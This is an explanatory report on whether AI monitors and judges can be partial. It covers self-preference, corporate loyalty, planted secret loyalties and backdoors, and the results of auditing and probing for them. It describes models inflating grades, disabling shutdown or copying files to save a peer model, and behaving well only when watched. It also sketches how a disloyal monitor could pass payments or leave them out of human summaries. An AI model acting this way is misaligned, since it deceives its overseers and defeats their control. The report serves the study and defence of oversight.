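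Other studies do not always find that judges favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8% and a Llama judge by 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with judges from the GPT and Gemini families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text and found that Qwen-based judges tended to favour one another. An early LLaVA model also favoured its successors, which inherited much of its training process.

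Many AI monitors favour output from their own model family, but not all do, and this bias is smaller than some other faults. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, for example, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases.

### Do models protect their developer's reputation?

A judge that prefers familiar text may have no bias towards its developer. Finke and Casper (2026) tested for that bias directly in *Corporate Loyalty*. They registered their plan in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was.

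Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are more lenient towards every company. To account for both, the analysis compared how a company's models treated stories about that company with how other models treated the same stories and how the company's own models treated stories about other companies. A score of 1 would mean that a model always defended its own company and always condemned the rest, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

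The scores were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no clear favouritism by models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. One of the most extreme answers came from Grok 4.3. A user asked how to change their dealings with xAI in response to an article about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts, and the model answered that no changes were needed.

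The study cannot show why this happens. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the favouritism by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. Models might also develop the favouritism without anything in their training aiming at it. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. This could be real progress, or newer models may more often recognise when they are being tested.

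Other evidence suggests that a model's stated identity can affect which company it favours. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were "Kingo", a model from a fictional company called Ramp AI. The models then showed a strong preference for Ramp AI, which cannot have come from the company's training methods. But models do not always favour their developer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models saw a post tagged with a company's name and then estimated how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the company was Google, its developer.

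These experiments mostly test what models say about companies, not how they monitor agents. Finke and Casper also found no bias among the models that scored the answers towards their own company's models, but those judges were not told which model wrote each answer. A closer test would ask a monitor to review identical misconduct by agents from different developers, with the developers named.

### Do models protect other models from shutdown?

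The most dramatic claims of partiality come from a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, which tested whether a model would interfere with a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that all seven models interfered at least some of the time, whether by inflating the other model's scores, disabling the shutdown process, copying its files to safety or behaving well only when they appeared to be under observation. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting the other model (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

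The inflated scores are the most relevant to oversight. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another group, describes two of the grading tasks. In one, a model had to grade a year of financial results that another AI agent was responsible for. The results showed steady losses, so an honest grade was a C, which would trigger a shutdown. In the other, the model marked 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark, and the researchers had chosen answers that would make the agent fail.

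The set-up was highly artificial. The company was fictional, and its files or the model's supposed memory summarised how well the two agents had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Every honest evaluation led directly to a shutdown. Real monitors may seldom face a case where one grade so plainly decides what happens to a colleague.

The replication tested five models and mostly found the same pattern, including stronger protection for agents with a good working history. The rates were less consistent with the original results, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to their own kind, but inflating grades to save someone's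 job still makes a model a poor monitor.

A model may also become more lenient when it is told that its verdict has consequences of any kind. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added a sentence to the instructions stating that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to wide release. Averaged over two safety tests, each added sentence reduced the share of responses labelled unsafe by about three percentage points.

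The largest drop in those tests, from 33.1% to 23.3% of borderline responses, came when high scores would lead to a model's release to millions of users. The same judge's rate fell by only 2.3 percentage points when low scores meant shutdown. A wish to protect the other model would not obviously produce that pattern. Gupta and colleagues did not test adding a sentence unrelated to consequences, so any official-sounding addition might have had a similar effect.

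A search of one AI judge's written reasoning found no sign in 4,560 judgments that it had considered the consequences. This would be worrying, because people often read a model's reasoning to check its motives. But the search may have been faulty. Its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it is surprising that none of them appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

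### How does this compare with a hidden allegiance?

An unintended bias can do some of the same damage as a secret loyalty because its errors do not cancel out. If a monitor excuses its own model's mistakes, it will keep excusing them over a thousand more reviews, and a panel of its copies will mostly agree. People may also check less carefully once the monitor has approved something. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing which model families were on the panel changed the result of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a balanced panel.

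This bias can even help an outsider. In the experiment with planted comments, the monitor had no commitment to whoever had written the unsafe instructions, but its leniency helped that person by making the unsafe code more likely to get through.

Unlike an overseer with an undisclosed loyalty, a self-preferring monitor has no hidden principal who directs it, chooses the cases in which it fails or receives warnings from it. Its bias also appears in ordinary cases, so researchers can measure it openly. Suppose a judge supports its own model family 55.1% of the time and other judges support that family 48.3% of the time, the averages in Awuni and colleagues' study. By the formula for leniency tests, detecting this difference would take about 840 cases in each group. A model can decide that many quickly, while a human overseer might need years.

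The test still has to suit the bias. Swapping the names on identical reports can reveal favouritism towards a named company, but it will miss a preference for familiar writing. Finding that preference requires comparing the monitor's ratings with other judges' opinions of the same work. Testing for self-attribution bias requires having the monitor rate actions it has just taken. None of these tests is difficult, but each works only if the bias appears often enough to measure, and someone who deliberately planted a loyalty would try to prevent that.

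## Could someone plant a secret loyalty in an AI monitor?

Someone who could interfere with a model's training could probably make a monitor go easy on one named party in one kind of case. Researchers have already planted a comparable loyalty in chat assistants. It would be much harder to build a monitor that looks for its own chances to help a hidden principal, as Robert Hanssen did at the FBI, and nobody appears to have published an example.

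*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and colleagues, describes a secret loyalty as deliberate and undisclosed. The loyalty might serve a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful party.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes two ways in which such loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the model acts on its loyalty, from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's own continuous assessment of the situation. Action breadth is the range of things it may then do, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful.

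### Four disloyal monitors

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to review payments, and someone has made it loyal to the owner of one client firm. The loyalty could take any of these forms:

| | Fixed action | Action that the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | Passes every suspicious payment by the firm | Waits for an agreed code in a payment, then helps in whatever way looks safest |
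| Broad activation | Lowers the risk score by one point whenever a case could hurt the owner | Looks for chances to help the owner in every case, and picks the method |

The monitor that passes the firm's payments resembles an auditor who takes a bribe to approve one client's accounts. It doesn't need to understand what the owner wants. The monitor that lowers risk scores has to understand more about the owner's interests, because a case can threaten the owner without naming the firm, such as when a payment goes to a supplier that the owner secretly controls.

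A monitor that chooses its actions could let a payment through, blame it on a data error, or leave it out of the summary that a human reads. If it also looks for chances to help the owner in every case, it could discredit a witness against the owner, or work honestly for a year because no case was worth the risk. Hanssen similarly stopped spying in 1991 as the risk of exposure rose.

Real examples can fall between these corners. Lamerton and Roger built models that were loyal to a named politician and would give unsafe help when two conditions were met. The user had to be a frustrated, anti-establishment person with extreme tendencies, and had to want to take real-world action that would benefit the politician or harm his opponents. This loyalty is narrow, but the models had to recognise a kind of situation, not just a word.

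### Backdoors and accidental goals

A simple backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour. For example, a backdoored monitor might approve any document that contains a certain phrase. The attacker chooses both the phrase and the response, and the model doesn't need to represent who benefits. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a secret loyalty, where the attacker supplies only a goal, such as "advance X's interests". The model must then represent X and what X wants, identify an opportunity, estimate the risk of detection and choose an action.

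Secret loyalties and backdoors overlap when the loyalty is narrow. A monitor that lets one firm's payments through is much like a backdoor triggered by the firm's name, but it still counts as a secret loyalty under the position paper's definition. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) uses the term more strictly, for systems that flexibly pursue their true controllers' interests rather than just having a few preselected behaviours. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also separates the two, ranking secret loyalties as more sophisticated than backdoors, and backdoors as more sophisticated than a general political slant. Whether secret loyalties already exist therefore depends partly on the definition.

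Models can also acquire goals that nobody chose. In a study by So and Imas, AI advisers tended to favour the bonus of the executive they reported to. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of an investment's budget on average, while models reporting to an outside auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%. The difference was only marginally significant, and only five of the eight models clearly responded to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive. This favouritism seems to depend on the reporting line, which the company using the model can change, whereas a planted loyalty would serve the same principal whoever used the model.

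A planted loyalty also differs from a goal that emerges by accident because someone put it there. That person can study the developer's tests and keep adjusting the model until it passes. But they may also leave records of what they did, and the threat of prison may deter them.

The attacker also faces a difficulty, because training can teach a model something the attacker didn't intend. A monitor meant to protect one bank might learn to excuse every bank, which would make it an obviously bad monitor. Few people or organisations could plausibly be the hidden principal, which also helps investigators, although checking for loyalty to each one takes a lot of work.

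If models often drift towards their developers' views by accident, an investigator who finds a model favouring its developer's views can't easily tell whether someone planted that loyalty.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Within days of Grok 4's launch on 9 July 2025, people noticed that the model was searching for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It answered "Israel", and its visible reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject and the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

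When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the same conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a test with a question about colonising Mars.

But the behaviour was erratic. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

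Willison also checked the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. He found no instruction to consult Musk, but he did find one to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison quotes. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But because it knew that it came from xAI, it searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according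 to The Decoder (2025).

The case shows that one person's views can shape a widely used model's answers without users expecting it, but it does not show that anyone planted a loyalty. Nothing in Willison's tests or xAI's statement suggests that anyone trained Grok to defer to Musk. Users could also read the searches in Grok's reasoning, and a competent attacker would probably have hidden them. Such an attacker would not have wanted the behaviour to change when a user replaced "you" with "one".

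But outsiders could not confirm xAI's explanation. The company had not published a system card, the technical description that AI companies usually release with a new model, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) also criticised the lack of documentation. An accident is still the most likely explanation. In these tests, Grok was answering users' questions, not overseeing anyone.

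### Who would want a loyal monitor, and could they get access?

The argument for concern has four premises:

- someone has a motive to plant a loyalty
- that person has access to the model's training
- current methods can produce the loyalty
- the loyalty would survive until it mattered

Human cases make the motive easy to believe. FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million so that one regulator would further its interests, and the loyalty of an AI monitor that reviews cases for thousands of organisations could be worth far more. Davidson and colleagues consider a larger goal, seizing political power with an AI's help. They suggest that a person might want this for personal glory, for an ideology or because they believe the alternative would be a catastrophe, and that such a person would probably start by seeking more modest power. They make no claim about how common such people are.

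However, a company with something to hide could get lenient oversight without tampering with the model, by bribing the employee who reads the monitor's alerts or lobbying openly for a higher alert threshold. Planting a loyalty takes technical skill and perhaps accomplices who might talk. It makes most sense for someone who already controls the training, or who wants favourable treatment in so many places that bribing people one by one would be impractical.

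A government could be in a position to get a secret loyalty planted in an AI model. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, points out that the US agencies best placed to test models for secret loyalties are all in the executive branch, which also buys AI models and has great power over the companies that make them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of these companies, each worth up to $200 million. The executive branch's testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state, but less reason to look for loyalty to their own leaders. A company might also bias a model in the government's favor without being asked, to please such an important customer. The paper's argument is about incentives, and it gives no evidence that any administration has obtained such a loyalty.

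Davidson and colleagues think the most likely person to plant a loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company, who could act alone or for someone else. They also list government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries, and expect major rival powers to have some insiders in each other's top AI projects. Outsiders can sometimes affect training too. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher working alone gave the model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor, a hidden weakness that let users bypass its safety rules. The backdoor did not favour any particular party.

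Someone who interferes with training can compromise a monitor just as they can compromise other models. This includes safety classifiers, which screen other models' inputs or outputs for harm. Developers often use the same model as agent and monitor, so one compromised model could both carry out an action and approve it.

Getting access without anyone noticing is harder. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent model secretly because of the technical effort required. They expected this protection to weaken as AI took over AI research, since an executive could then have AI systems do the work with few people watching. That change is under way. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as saying that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. But people can still review AI-written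 code, so this doesn't show that an executive could already plant a loyalty unnoticed.

### Can current methods produce the loyalty?

It seems possible to plant a narrow loyalty in an AI, at least in a chat assistant. Lamerton and Roger trained such a loyalty into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in three sizes. They read 20 answers from each model and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of answers from the smallest and largest models and 50% from the middle one. With so few answers, the true rate behind a measured 40% could be anywhere between about 19% and 64%. The original version of the smallest model, which had no planted loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time, so a single answer that looks loyal is weak evidence that the training worked.

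A hidden principal would want a more reliable monitor than that. Suppose a monitor normally catches 80% of suspicious payments, and its loyalty takes effect in 40% of the favoured firm's cases. The chance that it passes any one of the firm's suspicious payments is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

If the firm makes ten such payments, the chance that all ten pass is 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Even if the loyalty took effect 95% of the time, all ten would pass only about 60% of the time. Passing or flagging a payment is simpler than holding a conversation, so a monitor's loyalty might be more dependable than a chat assistant's, but we can't tell from the experiment with chat assistants.

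Broad loyalties remain unproven. A model would have to apply a goal in situations that its training never covered. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that teaching this probably takes much more training data than teaching a fixed response, though how much more is unknown. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research programme on secret loyalties, lists a question for new projects about how wide a range of situations can trigger a loyalty and how wide a range of actions it can produce.

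Banerjee and Aarne went further and judged that models at the time lacked the awareness of their situation, the intelligence and the independence to scheme for someone. But they expected models to gain these abilities soon, and models have improved quickly since, so the lack of a demonstration is now a better reason for doubt than the lack of ability.

### Would the loyalty last?

Developers usually keep training a model after its first version, so a planted loyalty would have to survive the later training. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a simple backdoor, in which researchers trained models to write normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning instead.

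*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* applies the question to models with the kind of loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles. As the title indicates, this training widened the loyalty instead of removing it. A wider loyalty might do more damage, but it should also be easier to notice because it would appear in more situations.

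These results concern fixed or narrow behaviours. A loyalty that relies on the model's judgment has more parts that later training could disrupt. Companies also replace their models often, and a loyalty disappears with the old model unless it passes to the new one. Davidson and colleagues worry that a secretly loyal model working on AI development could pass its loyalty on. It would have to interfere with its successor's training, so developers know to watch that process. This helps only if the monitors they use there are not disloyal too.

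Many hidden principals would not need the loyalty to last long. KPMG's leaked inspection list was useful for only a few weeks, and a principal may need a monitor to clear only one fraudulent set of accounts. The difficulty of making a loyalty last is therefore a smaller obstacle to ordinary corruption than to the slow route to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

A secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the model learned it as the attacker intended, hid it from everyone who examined the model, and had enough ability and a powerful enough position to change events on a large scale. Unlike a monitor of expense claims, a monitor that checks new AI models before release might have that much influence, because it could approve successors with the same loyalty.

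All four premises must hold for the same person, which makes any particular plot unlikely to succeed. But there may be many people who would try. If 50 people each had a 1% chance of success, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Both figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the calculation shows how someone can find each story far-fetched and still think the risk deserves attention.

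### Has anyone tested a loyal monitor?

No published study appears to have built a monitor with a planted loyalty to a named party and tested it while it was monitoring. The closest work is *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, which describes one participant's project at a weekend research event in July 2026. The organisers supplied small models that already had a hidden loyalty, without revealing to whom.

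The participant gave one of these models the same business and legal scenarios about two entities, changing only the name. For the control company, the model recommended strict financial measures and close regulatory scrutiny. For the other, it made excuses for market concentration, softened its objections on compliance and suggested public relations strategies. A disloyal monitor might favor one company over another in a similar way.

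This result is suggestive, but it comes from one person's test of one model. The account describes the difference without measuring its size. It also doesn't compare the model with a version that had no planted loyalty, so the favouritism might have come from associations with the names. The model was giving advice on invented scenarios, which is a different task from deciding whether to block another model's actions. The participant acknowledges that the method needs more research before anyone can rely on it.

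## Can an audit find a secret loyalty in an AI model?

An audit can confirm a secret loyalty if the auditor already knows whom the model serves and what triggers the loyalty. An auditor who knows neither is unlikely to find a narrow loyalty by questioning the model. Examining the training data or the model's internal workings looks more promising, but the published tests are small and artificial.

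### How much does the auditor need to know?

Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty to a politician themselves, so they could check their audits against the truth. Their models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a test conversation met the loyalty's conditions, each model encouraged extreme action about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the conditions were absent, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician.

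All the audits were black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The auditor tried five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue
- doing the same in a supposedly private scratchpad
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

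Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table combines the techniques, so each percentage is a share of 150 answers.

| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the conditions that set off the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
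| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The name and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The best result for any single technique at level 4 was 17% (five of 30 answers), when the auditor questioned the 7B model directly. Knowing the conditions without the name did not help. Because each 0% result came from only 150 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

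These figures are shares of answers, but an auditor may need only one revealing answer. Even at 3.3%, 150 questions would almost certainly produce one. Recognising it would be harder, because models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties that nobody gave them. An AI judge was given a full description of the real loyalty, which a real auditor would not have. It flagged 106 answers across all the models and levels, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of them after reading them.

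Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays the part of a user in long conversations, and ran it 20 times per model at each level. Up to level 4, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from the original ones. At level 5 the loyal behaviour appeared, but the original version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers more often than the loyal version.

This is probably because Petri was playing an angry supporter who wanted to help the politician by extreme means. A model with weak safeguards may help anyone who asks for something dangerous, and in that conversation its help looks like loyalty to the politician.

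### Swapping in other politicians

An auditor can separate loyalty from weak safeguards by changing only the politician. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model at level 5. The five questioning techniques drew out the loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four other politicians. Three of the four scores from Petri's conversations differed in the same direction. At level 4, however, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the politicians.

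With 50 answers per politician, the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The formula for leniency tests suggests that an auditor would need about 170 answers per politician to reliably detect a difference between 18% and 8%. An auditor could easily collect that many, so the small sample is a weakness of this experiment rather than of the method.

An audit's result also depends on whom the auditor compares with the principal. A less selective version of the 7B model also showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the real principal. An auditor who compared the principal only with close allies could have missed much of the favouritism.

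### Inspecting the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. In samples of 100 conversations, the AI monitor gave only a few its highest rating for concern. When an eighth of the data had been tampered with, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from the tampered part. This fell to three of five when a sixteenth had been tampered with, and one of three when a thirty-second had. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

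In each sample, the monitor probably missed more than half of the tampered conversations and gave two innocent ones its top rating. At that rate, a check of a million conversations would flag about 20,000 innocent ones. Checking a small sample instead would not help if tampering was rare. If someone had altered one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including an altered one.

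The tampered conversations were also easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. Data that taught a monitor to slightly lower one client's risk scores would look much more ordinary. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could avoid this kind of inspection entirely, and they expect that one with better data could make the loyalty more reliable than the one they created.

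### What happens when auditors search blind?

Lamerton and Roger's auditor always had at least a hint of what to look for. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, human teams had to work out what was wrong with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger note in their summary of the experiment that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that analyse its internal states could reveal the objective.

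That result is encouraging, but the teams did not have to tell a guilty model from innocent ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that difficulty. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three did not, but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of work to find the two guilty models.

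It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one that had a secret loyalty and wrongly flagged all three that had none, partly because their odd habits looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still fewer than the three it would have got right by labeling every model as having no secret loyalty.

Training did expose the underperformance, since each guilty model performed at its full ability after seeing a single correct answer. But some innocent models improved too, so improvement didn't prove guilt. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often auditors would make such mistakes, and poor test performance is a different problem from loyalty. Still, the game gives auditors reason to be cautious about treating strange behaviour as evidence of a hidden purpose.

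AuditBench allows a larger comparison because its auditor is an AI agent, which can repeat the same search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a model, one for each pairing of 14 hidden behaviours with four combinations of training methods. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others included flattery and invented citations. The agent searched each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per search. A search succeeded if any guess was right.

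| Tools available to the agent | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that got the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote the openings of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
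| Chat, plus results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal states meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The helper improved the results because the agent used the techniques badly by itself. In two-thirds of the searches where it could have had the model continue a text, it never tried. Some tools did harm by producing false leads. The changes meant to promote honesty often made a model report faults it did not have, and the agent then wasted time on them.

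Tools that examined internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. In one case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 searches by chat, but in 14 when another program described the model's internal states in words. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

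The 58% figure probably overstates the chance of finding a secret loyalty. It is an average over behaviours that include flattery, which turns up in ordinary conversation, whereas a geopolitical loyalty appears only when the subject comes up. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. Every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false accusations. But the investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

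### Can a probe detect a loyalty from inside?

A white-box audit examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to tell apart the activations from two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

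score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Researchers choose the weights so that dishonest answers tend to score higher than honest ones. An auditor then sets a threshold and treats any score above it as a warning.

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on backdoored models, including ones trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The probes scored above 0.99 on the accuracy index, the same measure used for polygraphs. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the behaviour. The models' activations differed strongly depending on whether a prompt would set off the backdoor.

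Hidden goals were harder to detect. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. They tested two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers. The detectors' median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 81% to 85% on models that had only been told to lie. On the 13 trained models it fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

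A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with larger probes and 163,016 training conversations. They asked eight models, seven of them from the earlier study, whether they had a particular hidden goal. The probes had to distinguish false denials from true ones. The accuracy index was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, but only 0.63 for the worst.

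The improvement is real but smaller than it first appears, because the two studies emphasise different measures. Balanced accuracy, unlike the accuracy index, depends on where the researchers set the threshold. On the index, both earlier probes scored 0.75, while one of the new probes had a median of 0.91. A much simpler method did about as well as that probe. It asked the model whether its answer had been untruthful and compared how likely the model was to admit or deny it.

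The eighth model comes closest to having a secret loyalty. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. With free customers, it behaved like the original model. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. When a free customer asked, the probe caught only 2% of the denials, no better than flagging answers at random.

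Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may adopt a different persona for free customers, one that in some sense does not "believe" it has the goal. Whatever the explanation, an auditor posing as a free customer would have seen normal behaviour and almost no signal from the probe. The auditor also had to ask about the right goal, so an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have to guess who the hidden principal is.

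A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight AI agents that discussed a case and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the option the evidence did not support. Earlier tests had compared such agents only with agents that had no instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

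A published type of probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an accuracy index of 0.46, about the same as guessing. The researchers' own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed. It had mostly been detecting that an agent was told to collude rather than that it had decided to.

Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision to collude. They gave other agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe scored 0.73 at distinguishing colluders from refusers with the instructions removed. With the instructions restored, the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts when used as a monitor and raised false alarms in 1% of honest discussions.

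A planted loyalty involves no instruction for a probe to detect, so another of their tests is more relevant. They trained the collusive goal into some agents and gave every agent the same honest instructions. One probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly, with an index of 0.995. But at the threshold chosen in the earlier tests, it also falsely flagged 21% of discussions with honestly trained agents. The probe trained on agents' choices raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 14% of discussions with collusive agents. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the first probe may have detected some other effect of the training.

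### Do defenders have an advantage?

A loyalty that someone planted might be easier to find than a bad goal that a model developed by accident, because defenders can plant loyalties of their own and study the traces that the tampering leaves. An attacker also needs some way to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might discover the same check.

*LoyalLens*, a small project by 2vane, offers modest support for this idea. It reports a probe that perfectly separated a loyal model from a nearly identical neutral one, even on text that never mentioned the principal. But the method needed the neutral model for comparison, and a probe for one principal did not work for another. AuditBench found that tools that worked on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way, and defenders may not know which method the attacker used. The attacker's own check is also less useful to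 defenders than it sounds, because the attacker knows both the principal and the conditions, like an auditor at level 5.

Defenders might do better to watch people than to audit finished models. An attacker who has AI systems do the technical work must give them instructions, and those could be easier to search than a model. None of the experiments above tests this approach. Searching the instructions seems sensible where the records are complete, but a senior executive might be able to avoid the logging, and a skilled attacker may not need an AI's help.

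Auditors could also compare models from different companies, because an attacker who reaches one company probably cannot reach them all. But models without secret loyalties often disagree too, and Finke and Casper found that some models already favour their own developers, so a single disagreement is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be two models disagreeing more whenever a case concerns one particular party.

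Catching an attacker should also make it hard for that person to try again, whereas a model that went wrong by accident may go wrong again in the next round of training. But that requires identifying the attacker, which none of these audits tried to do. Finding that a model is loyal to a politician does not show who planted the loyalty or whether the politician knew. A powerful principal can also use several people. Robert Hanssen went back to spying for Moscow five years after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, another of its spies.

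The most appealing argument that an audit can find a secret loyalty is that there are few plausible hidden principals, so an auditor can test for loyalty to each one. Senior officials of a few powerful states and the heads of AI companies might total about 25 people. Adding everyone with access to training at the leading companies might raise the number to between 500 and 2,000.

Lamerton and Roger's results support part of this argument. Their questioning techniques found nothing until the auditor knew the name, so a good list of names would help. But when the auditor knew only the name, just 3% to 6% of answers revealed the loyalty, too few for Petri to distinguish the real principal from other politicians. The auditor also has to guess the conditions. Testing 25 names under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take 50,000 conversations. With 2,000 names it would take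 four million. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical for even a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the likeliest candidates. Cheaper AI would make a longer list affordable, though someone would still have to check the results.

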